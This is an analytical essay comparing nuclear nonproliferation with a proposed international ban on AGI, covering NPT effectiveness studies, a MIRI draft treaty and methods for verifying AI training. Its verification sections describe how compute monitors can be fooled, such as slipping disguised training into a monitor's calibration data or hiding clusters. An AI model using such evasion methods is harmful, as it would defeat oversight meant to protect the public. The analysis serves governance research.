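States that stopped greatly outnumber those that built nuclear weapons. According to *Durable institution under fire*, a study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's future, more than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons and only ten built them. In *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation*, Müller and Schmidt (2010) ask why states give up "nuclear weapon activities," a phrase broad enough to cover early research like Sweden's. *Durable institution under fire* cites their work to support the view that the treaty and its surrounding institutions have been quite successful.

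Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) compares East Asia with the Middle East and emphasizes domestic economics. She argues that leaders who stake their political survival on trade and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons because a weapons program would drive away the customers and lenders they need. Leaders who rely on protected industries and nationalism have less to lose from one. Argentina and Brazil in the early 1990s closely fit the first pattern, and North Korea closely fits the second.

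South Korea and Taiwan fit the theory less well. Both already had booming export industries in the 1970s, when they were working toward a bomb. Their reliance on trade did not keep them from starting, though it probably made American threats more effective. India also fits poorly, since it began opening its economy in 1991 and tested weapons seven years later.

In *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, Mattiacci and Jones (2016) use a statistical model that treats proliferation as reversible to estimate how likely a state is to start a program, finish a weapon or turn back. They find that latency makes all three more likely. It helps a state build a bomb, but it also means the state gives up less by stopping, because a government that keeps its plants and engineers can start again. Brazil kept its centrifuges and South Africa kept its weapons-grade uranium. Sweden stopped with far less to fall back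 on, so latency cannot be a requirement.

They also find that the nonproliferation regime, meaning the treaty and the rules and institutions around it, discourages states from starting weapons programs but makes states that have started them less likely to give them up. This may be Miller's effect again, because if the rules deter less committed states, the states that start anyway will be the most determined.

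*The Right Tool for the Job*, a more recent working paper by Petrovics, compares ten kinds of foreign policy toward states that were seeking weapons between 1945 and 2012. Each observation is one country in one year. A program counts as growing if the state expanded its enrichment and reprocessing plants the following year, and as shrinking if it closed or reduced them.

| Policy toward the state | Years with the policy | Program grew, with the policy | Program grew, without it |
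|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions over its nuclear program | 208 | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Military threats meant to change its behavior | 26 | 23.1% | 14.4% |

Cooperation did better, although foreign aid on its own did not help. Agreements on civilian nuclear energy raised the share of years in which a program shrank from about 5 percent to over 12 percent, and limited defense agreements raised it from about 6 percent to over 13 percent. Petrovics concludes that lasting commitments reassure a government, while threats can convince it that it needs a bomb.

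The evidence that military threats make programs grow is thin. Programs grew in six of the 26 years that followed a threat, compared with about four normally. The gap is also small for sanctions, with growth in 34 of 208 years compared with about 30 normally. Governments also tend to threaten states whose programs look most alarming and to sign agreements with states that are already becoming friendlier. Petrovics matches each policy with what the program did a year later, but that doesn't remove this selection bias, because a state's intentions usually last longer than a year.

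Pooling so many decades also risks missing changes in the causes of proliferation, which Kaplow (2024) studies in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*. The factors that influenced a government's decision in 1955, when there was no nonproliferation treaty and several powers were openly building bombs, may not influence one today.

### Whether the treaty itself mattered

The effect of the NPT is even harder to isolate, because nearly every state has joined it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies that looked for a link between the treaty and proliferation. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

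Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt in 2016. They also treated each country in each year as a separate observation. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, as a stand-in for how much it wanted nuclear weapons, then compared members with very similar nonmembers. According to CSIS, they estimated the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it.

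The figures make more sense as a comparison among states that had some reason to want a bomb. Neither figure can be the chance that an ordinary country starts a program, because more than half of all nonmembers would then have started one within eleven years, and far fewer did.

The main objection is that states choose whether to join. A government that doesn't want nuclear weapons gives up nothing by signing, and it gets access to nuclear technology in return. Members might therefore build fewer bombs than nonmembers even if the treaty had no effect.

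Suppose 100 countries could build a bomb. Eighty have no interest in one, and the other 20 are tempted, each with a 50 percent chance of starting a program whether or not it joins the treaty. Most of the uninterested countries join, and most of the tempted ones stay out.

| | Join the treaty | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterested countries | 76, and none starts a program | 4, and none starts a program |
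| Tempted countries | 4, and 2 start a program | 16, and 8 start a program |
| Programs among all countries | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

Nonmembers are 16 times as likely to start a program, although the treaty has no effect. Suppose instead that all 100 countries were equally tempted, each with a 40 percent chance of starting a program outside the treaty, and that joining reduced that chance to 2.5 percent. The bottom row would look the same, but the treaty would have prevented 30 programs. A researcher who has only the totals cannot determine which case is real.

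Fuhrmann and Lupu's pairing is meant to solve this problem. In the first world, a researcher who compared tempted members only with tempted nonmembers would find a rate of 50 percent in both groups and correctly conclude that the treaty did nothing. But the researcher has to know which countries are tempted, and tempted governments have strong reasons to hide it. If only half of them showed any sign of temptation, then among the countries that looked uninterested, 1 of 78 members and 4 of 12 nonmembers would start a program, and the treaty would again seem to work very well.

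CSIS suggests that the treaty's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question," one that no analysis of the existing data can settle. It adds that so few states have built weapons that recoding one or two cases can change a result. But Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their finding. The hidden factor most likely to matter is a government's secret lack of interest or secret ambition, and both would make the treaty look more effective than it is. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than sixfold but unlikely to be zero.

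States' reasons for joining the treaty also matter. In *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, Herzog (2025) groups the explanations under national security, international pressure, global norms, membership benefits, and domestic politics, and stresses that several causes can operate at once. The treaty might actually restrain a state that joined under pressure while it still wanted a bomb, or one whose new leaders inherit a promise they would not have made. The shah's government ratified the treaty for Iran in 1970, and since 1979 the Islamic Republic has had to decide whether leaving would do it more harm than good.

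The individual cases suggest that the treaty helped, but only to a limited extent. Sweden gave up its plans before there was a treaty to sign. South Korea ratified it with a weapons program under way and kept trying to buy the French plant for another nine months. American pressure changed Park's mind. But the treaty gave that pressure a legal basis, and inspections made it harder for a member to build a bomb before anyone could react.

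### A bargain between the superpowers

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains why the two superpowers were willing to apply that pressure even to their own allies, whose bombs they might have been expected to tolerate. In the 1950s, American officials considered letting some allies have nuclear weapons.

Coe and Vaynman think such a policy is self-defeating. If the United States lets its allies build bombs, the Soviet Union will let its own allies do the same, and neither side gains much on the other. Both also lose influence, because an ally with its own bomb needs its protector less, as the United States had learned from France and the Soviet Union from China. The superpowers were therefore better off agreeing that nobody else should have the bomb, even though they were rivals in almost everything else.

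The superpowers lacked the resources to force every state to comply. The treaty offered a deal that most states would accept willingly, so the superpowers had to coerce only the few that refused. A state also had more reason to accept if it expected the superpowers to stop its rivals too. Coe and Vaynman call the coercive part a cartel and the voluntary part a grand bargain, and argue that neither would have worked alone.

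They support the theory with the history of the treaty's negotiation and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Coe's review of Miller's book adds that Kennedy worried Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with a bomb, and that the committee advising President Johnson after China's test concluded that the United States could stop proliferation only with Soviet cooperation. The South African case also fits, since a Soviet satellite found the Kalahari test site in 1977 and the Soviet Union told the Americans.

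Unlike many earlier authors, Coe and Vaynman conclude that the nonproliferation regime has reduced proliferation substantially. They argue that the treaty's effect should not be measured separately from that of the superpowers' pressure, because the two depended on each other. Their theory explains less well why the United States tolerated Israel's arsenal and set aside its objections to Pakistan's, and why the Soviet Union did not criticize India's test in 1974.

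The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), thinks Coe and Vaynman give France and China too much weight. He stresses the Soviet fear of a West German bomb and the superpowers' ability, by the late 1960s, to destroy each other, which pushed both to stabilize Europe. These causes are compatible with collusion, but they would make it a product of one period in the Cold War.

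The treaty kept gaining support after the Soviet Union collapsed, which is a larger difficulty for the collusion explanation. As CSIS points out, France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined in the 1990s, and members made the treaty permanent in 1995. American dominance may have replaced collusion for a time. Most members may also have come to value the treaty for their own reasons, chiefly because it restrained their neighbors.

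If great-power cooperation is essential, the treaty is now in more danger than its membership suggests. *Durable institution under fire* warns that enforcement and reform become harder when more great powers have to agree. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January 2026 Quincy Institute brief, expects an approaching three-way arms race among the United States, Russia and China to erode nonproliferation. Since 2024, Russia has protected North Korea from UN monitors, the kind of defection that is most damaging according to Coe and Vaynman's theory.

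### What the nuclear powers did about Article VI

The five recognized nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament in return for the others' restraint. The world's arsenals held an estimated total of nearly 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The number rose to about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000. Nuclear powers can fairly claim to have eliminated more than four fifths of the peak stockpile.

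Article VI probably did not cause the reductions. The arsenals grew for the treaty's first 16 years, and the deepest cuts came when the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow had much less use for the weapons. No nuclear power has negotiated the elimination of its whole arsenal. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must conclude such negotiations as well as pursue them, but the opinion was not binding.

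The nuclear powers have also not kept several more specific promises. In 1995 the treaty's members agreed to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Governments finished the text on time, but the ban has never taken effect. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In 2000 the five powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals but set no date.

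New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let them inspect each other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and no treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. China has never accepted such limits. It had about 600 warheads in early 2025, according to SIPRI, nearly twice as many as five years earlier.

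The NPT has therefore restrained the states without nuclear weapons much more than the states with them. Nobody can punish a nuclear power for failing to disarm. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, asked the International Court of Justice to hold the nuclear states to their obligation. The court dismissed the three remaining cases in 2016 without ruling on whether any state had broken it.

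This imbalance has caused much anger but little proliferation. Many non-nuclear states responded by negotiating a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. It took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. There is no clear case of a state that built a bomb because the five failed to disarm. India complained about the inequality for decades, but in 1968 an Indian diplomat called part of that complaint tactical. Most members seem to stay because they don't want their neighbors to have the bomb, and that reason holds whether or not the great powers disarm.

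The nuclear powers also have more to overcome at home than the states that gave up weapons did. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* defines a "hard case" as a state that dismantles its whole arsenal despite having an active weapons industry with people invested in it and a public culture that treats the weapons as essential. No state with both has disarmed yet. South Africa had the industry, but its public didn't know about the weapons and so never came to rely on them.

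## Whether a ban on AGI could be checked as nuclear programs are

States comply with the NPT partly because they can check whether their neighbors are complying. They can do this because every nuclear weapon needs a roughly fixed amount of a scarce material, the plants that make the material are large, and turning a civilian program into a weapon takes time. A government that halted its work on AGI would also want to know that its rivals had halted theirs.

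Most proposals for checking such a ban rely on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, which comes mainly from specialized chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Aaron Scher of MIRI had described an early version in a talk that year, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* MIRI's leaders believe that superintelligence, AI far smarter than people at all intellectual work, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods.

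### The MIRI draft treaty

The draft is meant to stop AI development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs, and counts chips in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
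| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs advance approval, approved methods and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together or networked | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The ban on training would affect AI companies immediately, because its threshold is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit compute instead and describe their thresholds as best guesses.

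Under the draft treaty, states would locate their existing chips, move the smaller clusters into monitored facilities, and track new chips from the factory onward. The treaty text gives them 120 days, but according to an appendix, the smallest clusters are expected to take two years. People could keep using existing AI models, but the treaty would ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

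### Chips compared with fissile material

Fewer companies can make AI chips than can make nuclear equipment. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Scher thinks about three factories produce nearly all the main processors, though he calls this speculative. Inspectors could monitor three factories much more easily than all the workshops that might make centrifuge parts.

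But this concentration could end. China already makes some AI chips of its own. Only a handful of states could enrich uranium in the 1960s, but Khan's network later sold the technology to three more.

Chips are also harder to detect than fissile material. A chip that is switched off gives off nothing, and a chip used for forbidden training carries no trace like the uranium particles inspectors found at Syria's bombed reactor. Smugglers can pack chips in a suitcase. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

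The nearest equivalent to a uranium balance would be a balance of computing time. A chip can perform only so many operations a second, so inspectors could compare how much computing a data center could have done with the work its operator declared. They could rerun a small sample of that work on other machines to see whether the results matched. As in South Africa, the method would work only if inspectors knew about every facility.

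If inspectors controlled the production of new AI chips, a hidden stock would gradually become less useful, because a chip typically has a working life of only a few years. Highly enriched uranium, by contrast, stays usable for decades.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, have no nuclear equivalent. A state that ships its uranium abroad no longer has it, but a company that hands over or deletes its weights may have kept a copy, and no inspector could prove otherwise. Someone who stole weights would need only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than it took to train it, whereas someone who stole a bomb design would still need fissile material. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

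By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. The MIRI draft limits further training of these models but does not recall them. It therefore depends on development stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model.

### Why a fixed limit loosens every year

The IAEA has for decades used the same "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of nuclear material that could be enough for a bomb. A better bomb design needs somewhat less plutonium, but physics sets a minimum. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI, and the compute needed for a given capability has fallen steadily as researchers have found better training methods.

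If that compute falls by a factor of *r* each year, a limit left unchanged for *t* years becomes *r*ᵗ times too loose. After five years, the limit would be 3⁵, or 243, times too loose at a factor of three, and 6⁵, or 7,776, times too loose at a factor of six. The table applies this to the MIRI draft, showing how long 16 H100s, the most anyone could own without monitoring, would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today.

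| Years after the limit | Too loose by, at 3 times a year | Training time | Too loose by, at 6 times a year | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 years | – | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 times | 8 months | 6 times | 4 months |
| 3 | 27 times | 27 days | 216 times | 3 days |
| 5 | 243 times | 3 days | 7,776 times | 2 hours |

After five years at the slower rate, the run would need about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so its owner would not even have to report it.

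These rates are very uncertain. Scher and colleagues take the factor of three from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, who estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Across that range, a compute limit left unchanged for five years would become between about 20 and 4,100 times too loose. A factor of six a year is slightly faster than the fastest rate in the range. Ho's team also measured performance by how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities.

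Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might learn of the next such idea only after someone has used it.

The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts revise it regularly, using tests that show when a model has matched an earlier one with less compute. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body lower limits immediately for 30 days. But inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 after five years. At a factor of six, it would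 take about 13, which is below the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring.

This is why the draft also restricts research. Even an imperfect ban could be useful. If it cut the yearly factor from 3 to 1.5, the limit would be about 8 times too loose after five years instead of 243. But nobody has measured how much a ban would slow progress.

Checking a research ban is also much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organizations and protect whistleblowers. They would probably notice a large secret project, but they could easily miss a few people trying out a new idea on ordinary computers. In his talk, Scher called this one of the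 plan's weak points.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The knowledge spread anyway, but a state still had to make the fissile material for a bomb. In AI, better knowledge reduces the amount of hardware a developer needs. A ban on AGI would therefore have to control knowledge, which nuclear secrecy failed to do.

### Large data centers and small ones

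One H100 chip draws about 700 watts. A data center with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and its substation and power lines show up on satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips, but their confidence drops quickly below that size. They also suggest visiting aluminum smelters, which use a lot of power too, to make sure that none has become a secret data center.

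| H100s | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Difficult |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the draft's main limit in 12 days, but with current methods it would only produce a model roughly comparable to the good open models of 2025. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which several governments had begun to require extra scrutiny by 2024. Small hidden clusters are a tolerable risk as long as training methods don't improve, so the chip limits won't be very effective unless the research ban succeeds.

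Belfield expected the largest training runs to need about 5 gigawatts by 2030, as much as a city of a million people uses. If AGI takes that much power, nobody could build it in secret. He adds that his comparison with nuclear technology is weaker if methods improve greatly or if developers learn to spread training over many sites.

Seeing a data center does not reveal what its chips are doing. American analysts in 1963 had a similar problem with China's nuclear plants, but had time to watch, because a state needs months or years to get from a reactor to a bomb. An AI operator can switch from permitted to forbidden work by loading different software onto the same chips. Occasional visits would be useless against this, because 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. The draft calls for continuous monitoring inside every declared facility and would require operators to switch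 off any chips that inspectors could not check.

The draft is also harder to leave than the NPT. North Korea had to give only three months' notice and kept its plants. Under the MIRI draft, a state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment before leaving. Critics could object that a government determined to leave would keep the chips. Scher and colleagues concede that scrapping all AI chips and the factories that make them might delay a violator by a decade or more. They decided against it because they trust monitoring to work and want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

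### What researchers have built and tested

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that this kind of checking could work for AI treaties. It reviews how governments verified nonproliferation treaties, American–Soviet arms limits and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest system of each kind had no known major failure, although few states had seriously tried to cheat under any of them. Weaker, earlier systems did fail, notably in Iraq.

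Baker concluded that states could reduce the main difficulties of checking AI training to levels they had managed in the nuclear case, but only "with certain preparations." Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets or weakening security. Governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, with the authority to expand it later, as the IAEA expanded its own. His argument covered training on thousands of specialized chips and would no longer hold if ordinary chips offered a way around the rules.

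By 2026, engineers had made some progress in the laboratory. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a monitor only on current from permitted work, when the chip was either idle or running a finished model (inference). The monitor raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, it caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds.

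An inspector needs an honest recording of permitted work to set the monitor's alarm level, but the operator controls the chip while the inspector makes that recording. When Kimpson slipped 18 stretches of training, totaling a minute and a half, into the 340 stretches used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed every instance of one kind of disguised training. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so an inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong. By comparison, Dimona's staff had needed weeks to prepare each deception.

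Kimpson's experiment also used a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat the monitor. The monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency held, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms from isolated chips, because a large training run uses thousands at once, but nobody has shown that the method works for a whole data center.

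Kimpson reports two other tests from 2026 that took the opposite approach and taught a program to recognize training from examples. Gargiulo and Kulp's program told training apart from other work with 97 percent accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98 percent across nine types of chip. Both did worse against some disguises that were not in their examples. Rahman and Tajdari's program caught only 43 percent of the disguised training in the worst case. Gargiulo and Kulp made up most of the drop with a second test.

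*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust. This could reveal undeclared work, but it would not show whether the declared work is allowed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents mathematical proofs that an operator ran a model as claimed. The proofs take milliseconds, compared with minutes for earlier methods, but they do not cover training.

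A simpler idea is to connect groups of chips with slow cables. Large training runs need chips to exchange data constantly, while inference needs very little exchange. This limit would work against the training methods of 2025 but could fail if developers learned to train with less communication, so the MIRI draft also bans research into how to do that.

Chips that report on their own work would be the best solution, but they would have to resist tampering by a government that owns them. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that such chips were two to five years away, and they saw little recent progress toward them. Governments have done even less on Baker's other preparation, since no international body inspects AI chips yet. His conclusion may still be right, but states have not met the conditions he set.

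### When running a model becomes dangerous

Nearly all these methods are meant to distinguish training from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Some models now give better answers when they use more compute on a question, and developers can improve a finished model with fairly little extra training. A company could therefore make an AI system more capable without a training run large enough to break the limit.

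A permitted model that does AI research is harder to check, because inspectors would have to know what it was working on as well as whether it was running. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved considerably since, so the treaty might now have to restrict some uses of existing models. Its drafters admit that this would require more invasive checks and might prove impossible.

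### The secrets inspectors would see

Brazil could keep its centrifuges at Resende hidden because inspectors needed to know only about the uranium. Under MIRI's draft treaty, developers would have to disclose all the code and data for any training run above 10²² FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. The inspectors could not take storage devices away, but they could remember a better training method they had seen. Such a method is a trade secret and also reduces the compute needed for training, so inspections could spread the knowledge that the treaty is meant to contain.

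Baker is more optimistic that inspections can be compatible with secrecy. He points out that almost all states disclosed the locations of their civilian nuclear plants, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He thinks states could accept inspectors near their AI chips if the inspection methods protected data and software. A sensor like Kimpson's is promising here because it measures only electric current.

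Armies and intelligence agencies also own clusters larger than 16 H100s, often for work unrelated to AI. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at these sites. Its drafters acknowledge that other members might find this unfair. A government that wanted to hide a training run would also have good reason to put it at one of these sites.

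## Whether governments and companies would keep to a ban on AGI

Even perfect inspections would only reveal violations of a ban on AGI. For the ban to hold, governments would also have to want it and be willing to act against violators. Political conditions helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The great powers gained from a rule that let them keep their own weapons, and they could protect allies that went without. The bomb had almost no civilian use, everyone knew what it had done to Hiroshima, and the system could survive a few failures.

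*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds the comparison useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. She selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so her sample leans toward people who already found the comparison useful. But she is right that someone can learn from the NPT without believing a copy of it would work for AI.

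### Asking the strongest states to abstain

Unlike the NPT, a ban on AGI would have to restrain the strongest states. The United States and China are the two most likely to build AGI. Together they control more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI, according to Klyman and Piliero (2024) in *AI and the A-bomb*.

Supporters of a ban answer that every government wants its country to survive. Even a government that hopes to cheat would prefer that all the others comply, and the nuclear powers shared little more than that preference in 1968. This argument is good for a government that is sure AGI would kill everyone, including its builders, but weaker for one that thinks a catastrophe is merely possible.

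Suppose a government counts winning the race as a gain of 1 and a catastrophe as a loss of 9, compared with a world where nobody builds AGI. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, building AGI without a rival is worth (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 1 − 10*p*, so the government gains by building whenever it puts the risk below 10 percent. If it expects a rival to build AGI anyway, abstaining would no longer prevent a catastrophe, so it may race even if it thinks the risk is much higher. These numbers are invented, but they show how two governments that both want to survive could disagree about a ban if they estimate the risk differently.

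American leaders have mostly talked about winning. In 2026 President Donald Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that the country would stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He has also said that "whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's name for AI, which is short for "super intelligence" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). President Xi Jinping was more cautious and said AI must always stay under human control, but he did not commit China to any limit on developing it.

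### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The Baruch Plan is a closer precedent for an AGI ban, because it would have required the strongest state to give up the weapon too. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented it to the United Nations in June 1946 on behalf of the United States, then the only state with the bomb. The plan grew out of a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee had concluded that inspectors could never keep up if each nation ran its own plants for dangerous nuclear work, so an international authority would have controlled the world's uranium and done all such work itself. Once the system was working, the United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had. Baruch added that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

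Hatz draws on Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's history of the plan. They describe the years after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. Governments considered proposals that would normally have looked naive. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had proposed international control to Churchill and Roosevelt before the first bomb test.

The two governments could not agree on who would go first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls later. The United States refused, and in July, during the talks, it tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of December, but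 the Soviet Union abstained, and the plan could not take effect without its consent.

Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on the growing tension between the two powers, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political maneuvering in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues, in another study Hatz reviews, stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American superiority. According to Asterisk, Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up his. If Gromyko was right, a better draft of the plan would also have failed.

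The Americans also overestimated how long their monopoly would last, which made it look more valuable than it was. An American intelligence report in 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one within months of the report.

A freeze on AI development would leave the United States ahead, so China could reasonably see it as Moscow saw Baruch's plan. But governments that acted before anyone had AGI would be asking for less than Baruch did, because no country would have to hand over a weapon or wait while another held a monopoly. They would lose this advantage of acting early as soon as one country built AGI or convinced the others that it was about to.

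### Security without AGI

South Korea could do without a bomb partly because American troops protected it. After India's test in 1974, the United States repeated its promises to defend allies that stayed non-nuclear, and the Soviet Union held back its own allies. But under a ban on AGI, no stronger state could protect the United States and China from each other.

A nuclear power that kept to a ban on AGI may still be able to deter an invasion by one that cheated. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all its enemy's weapons at once, using a plan it could never test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its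 systems from outside networks.

Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that fears its missiles will soon be useless may not wait to find out whether it is right. Fearon's argument also doesn't apply to states without nuclear weapons, which would need some other reason to stay out of the race.

A share of AI's benefits could give states a reason to keep to a ban. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace," a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe under which states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and jointly withhold essential inputs from countries that didn't join. The benefit sharing resembles the NPT's promise of civilian nuclear technology. Under a complete ban there would be no AGI to share, but states could still share existing AI systems, which have far more uses than a nuclear reactor.

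Libya and Ukraine learned that a later government may not honor a promise of security. A state that stopped its AGI work would risk less than Ukraine did, because it would keep its engineers and could start again fairly quickly. That makes a ban safer to join but also easier to abandon.

### The money in AI

AI is valuable in almost every industry, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy and only armies have any use for a bomb. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) gives this as one of the main reasons the comparison between AI and nuclear technology fails. Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude bomb changes a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves. A developer therefore profits from each improvement, and no single one obviously crosses a threshold. They accept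 that superintelligence might one day give its creator a lasting lead, but they call it an ambiguous and unproven concept.

Klyman and Piliero also argue that civilian and military uses are harder to separate for AI than for nuclear technology. A reactor can run without the plants that make bomb material, whereas the same AI system can help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate how separate the nuclear uses are, since enrichment plants can serve both purposes. Still, a state can use nuclear power without owning a bomb, while a treaty against AGI would forbid the product that companies hope to sell.

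Private companies do most AI development. In 2023 they produced 51 notable machine learning models, while governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. A company that stops on its own may lose customers to competitors that continue. Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, thinks this competition is already making companies cut corners on safety.

A national law would bind every company in the country at once, but companies could then complain about competitors abroad. Trump has said he would accept "reasonable" AI rules, though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value," according to Frudd.

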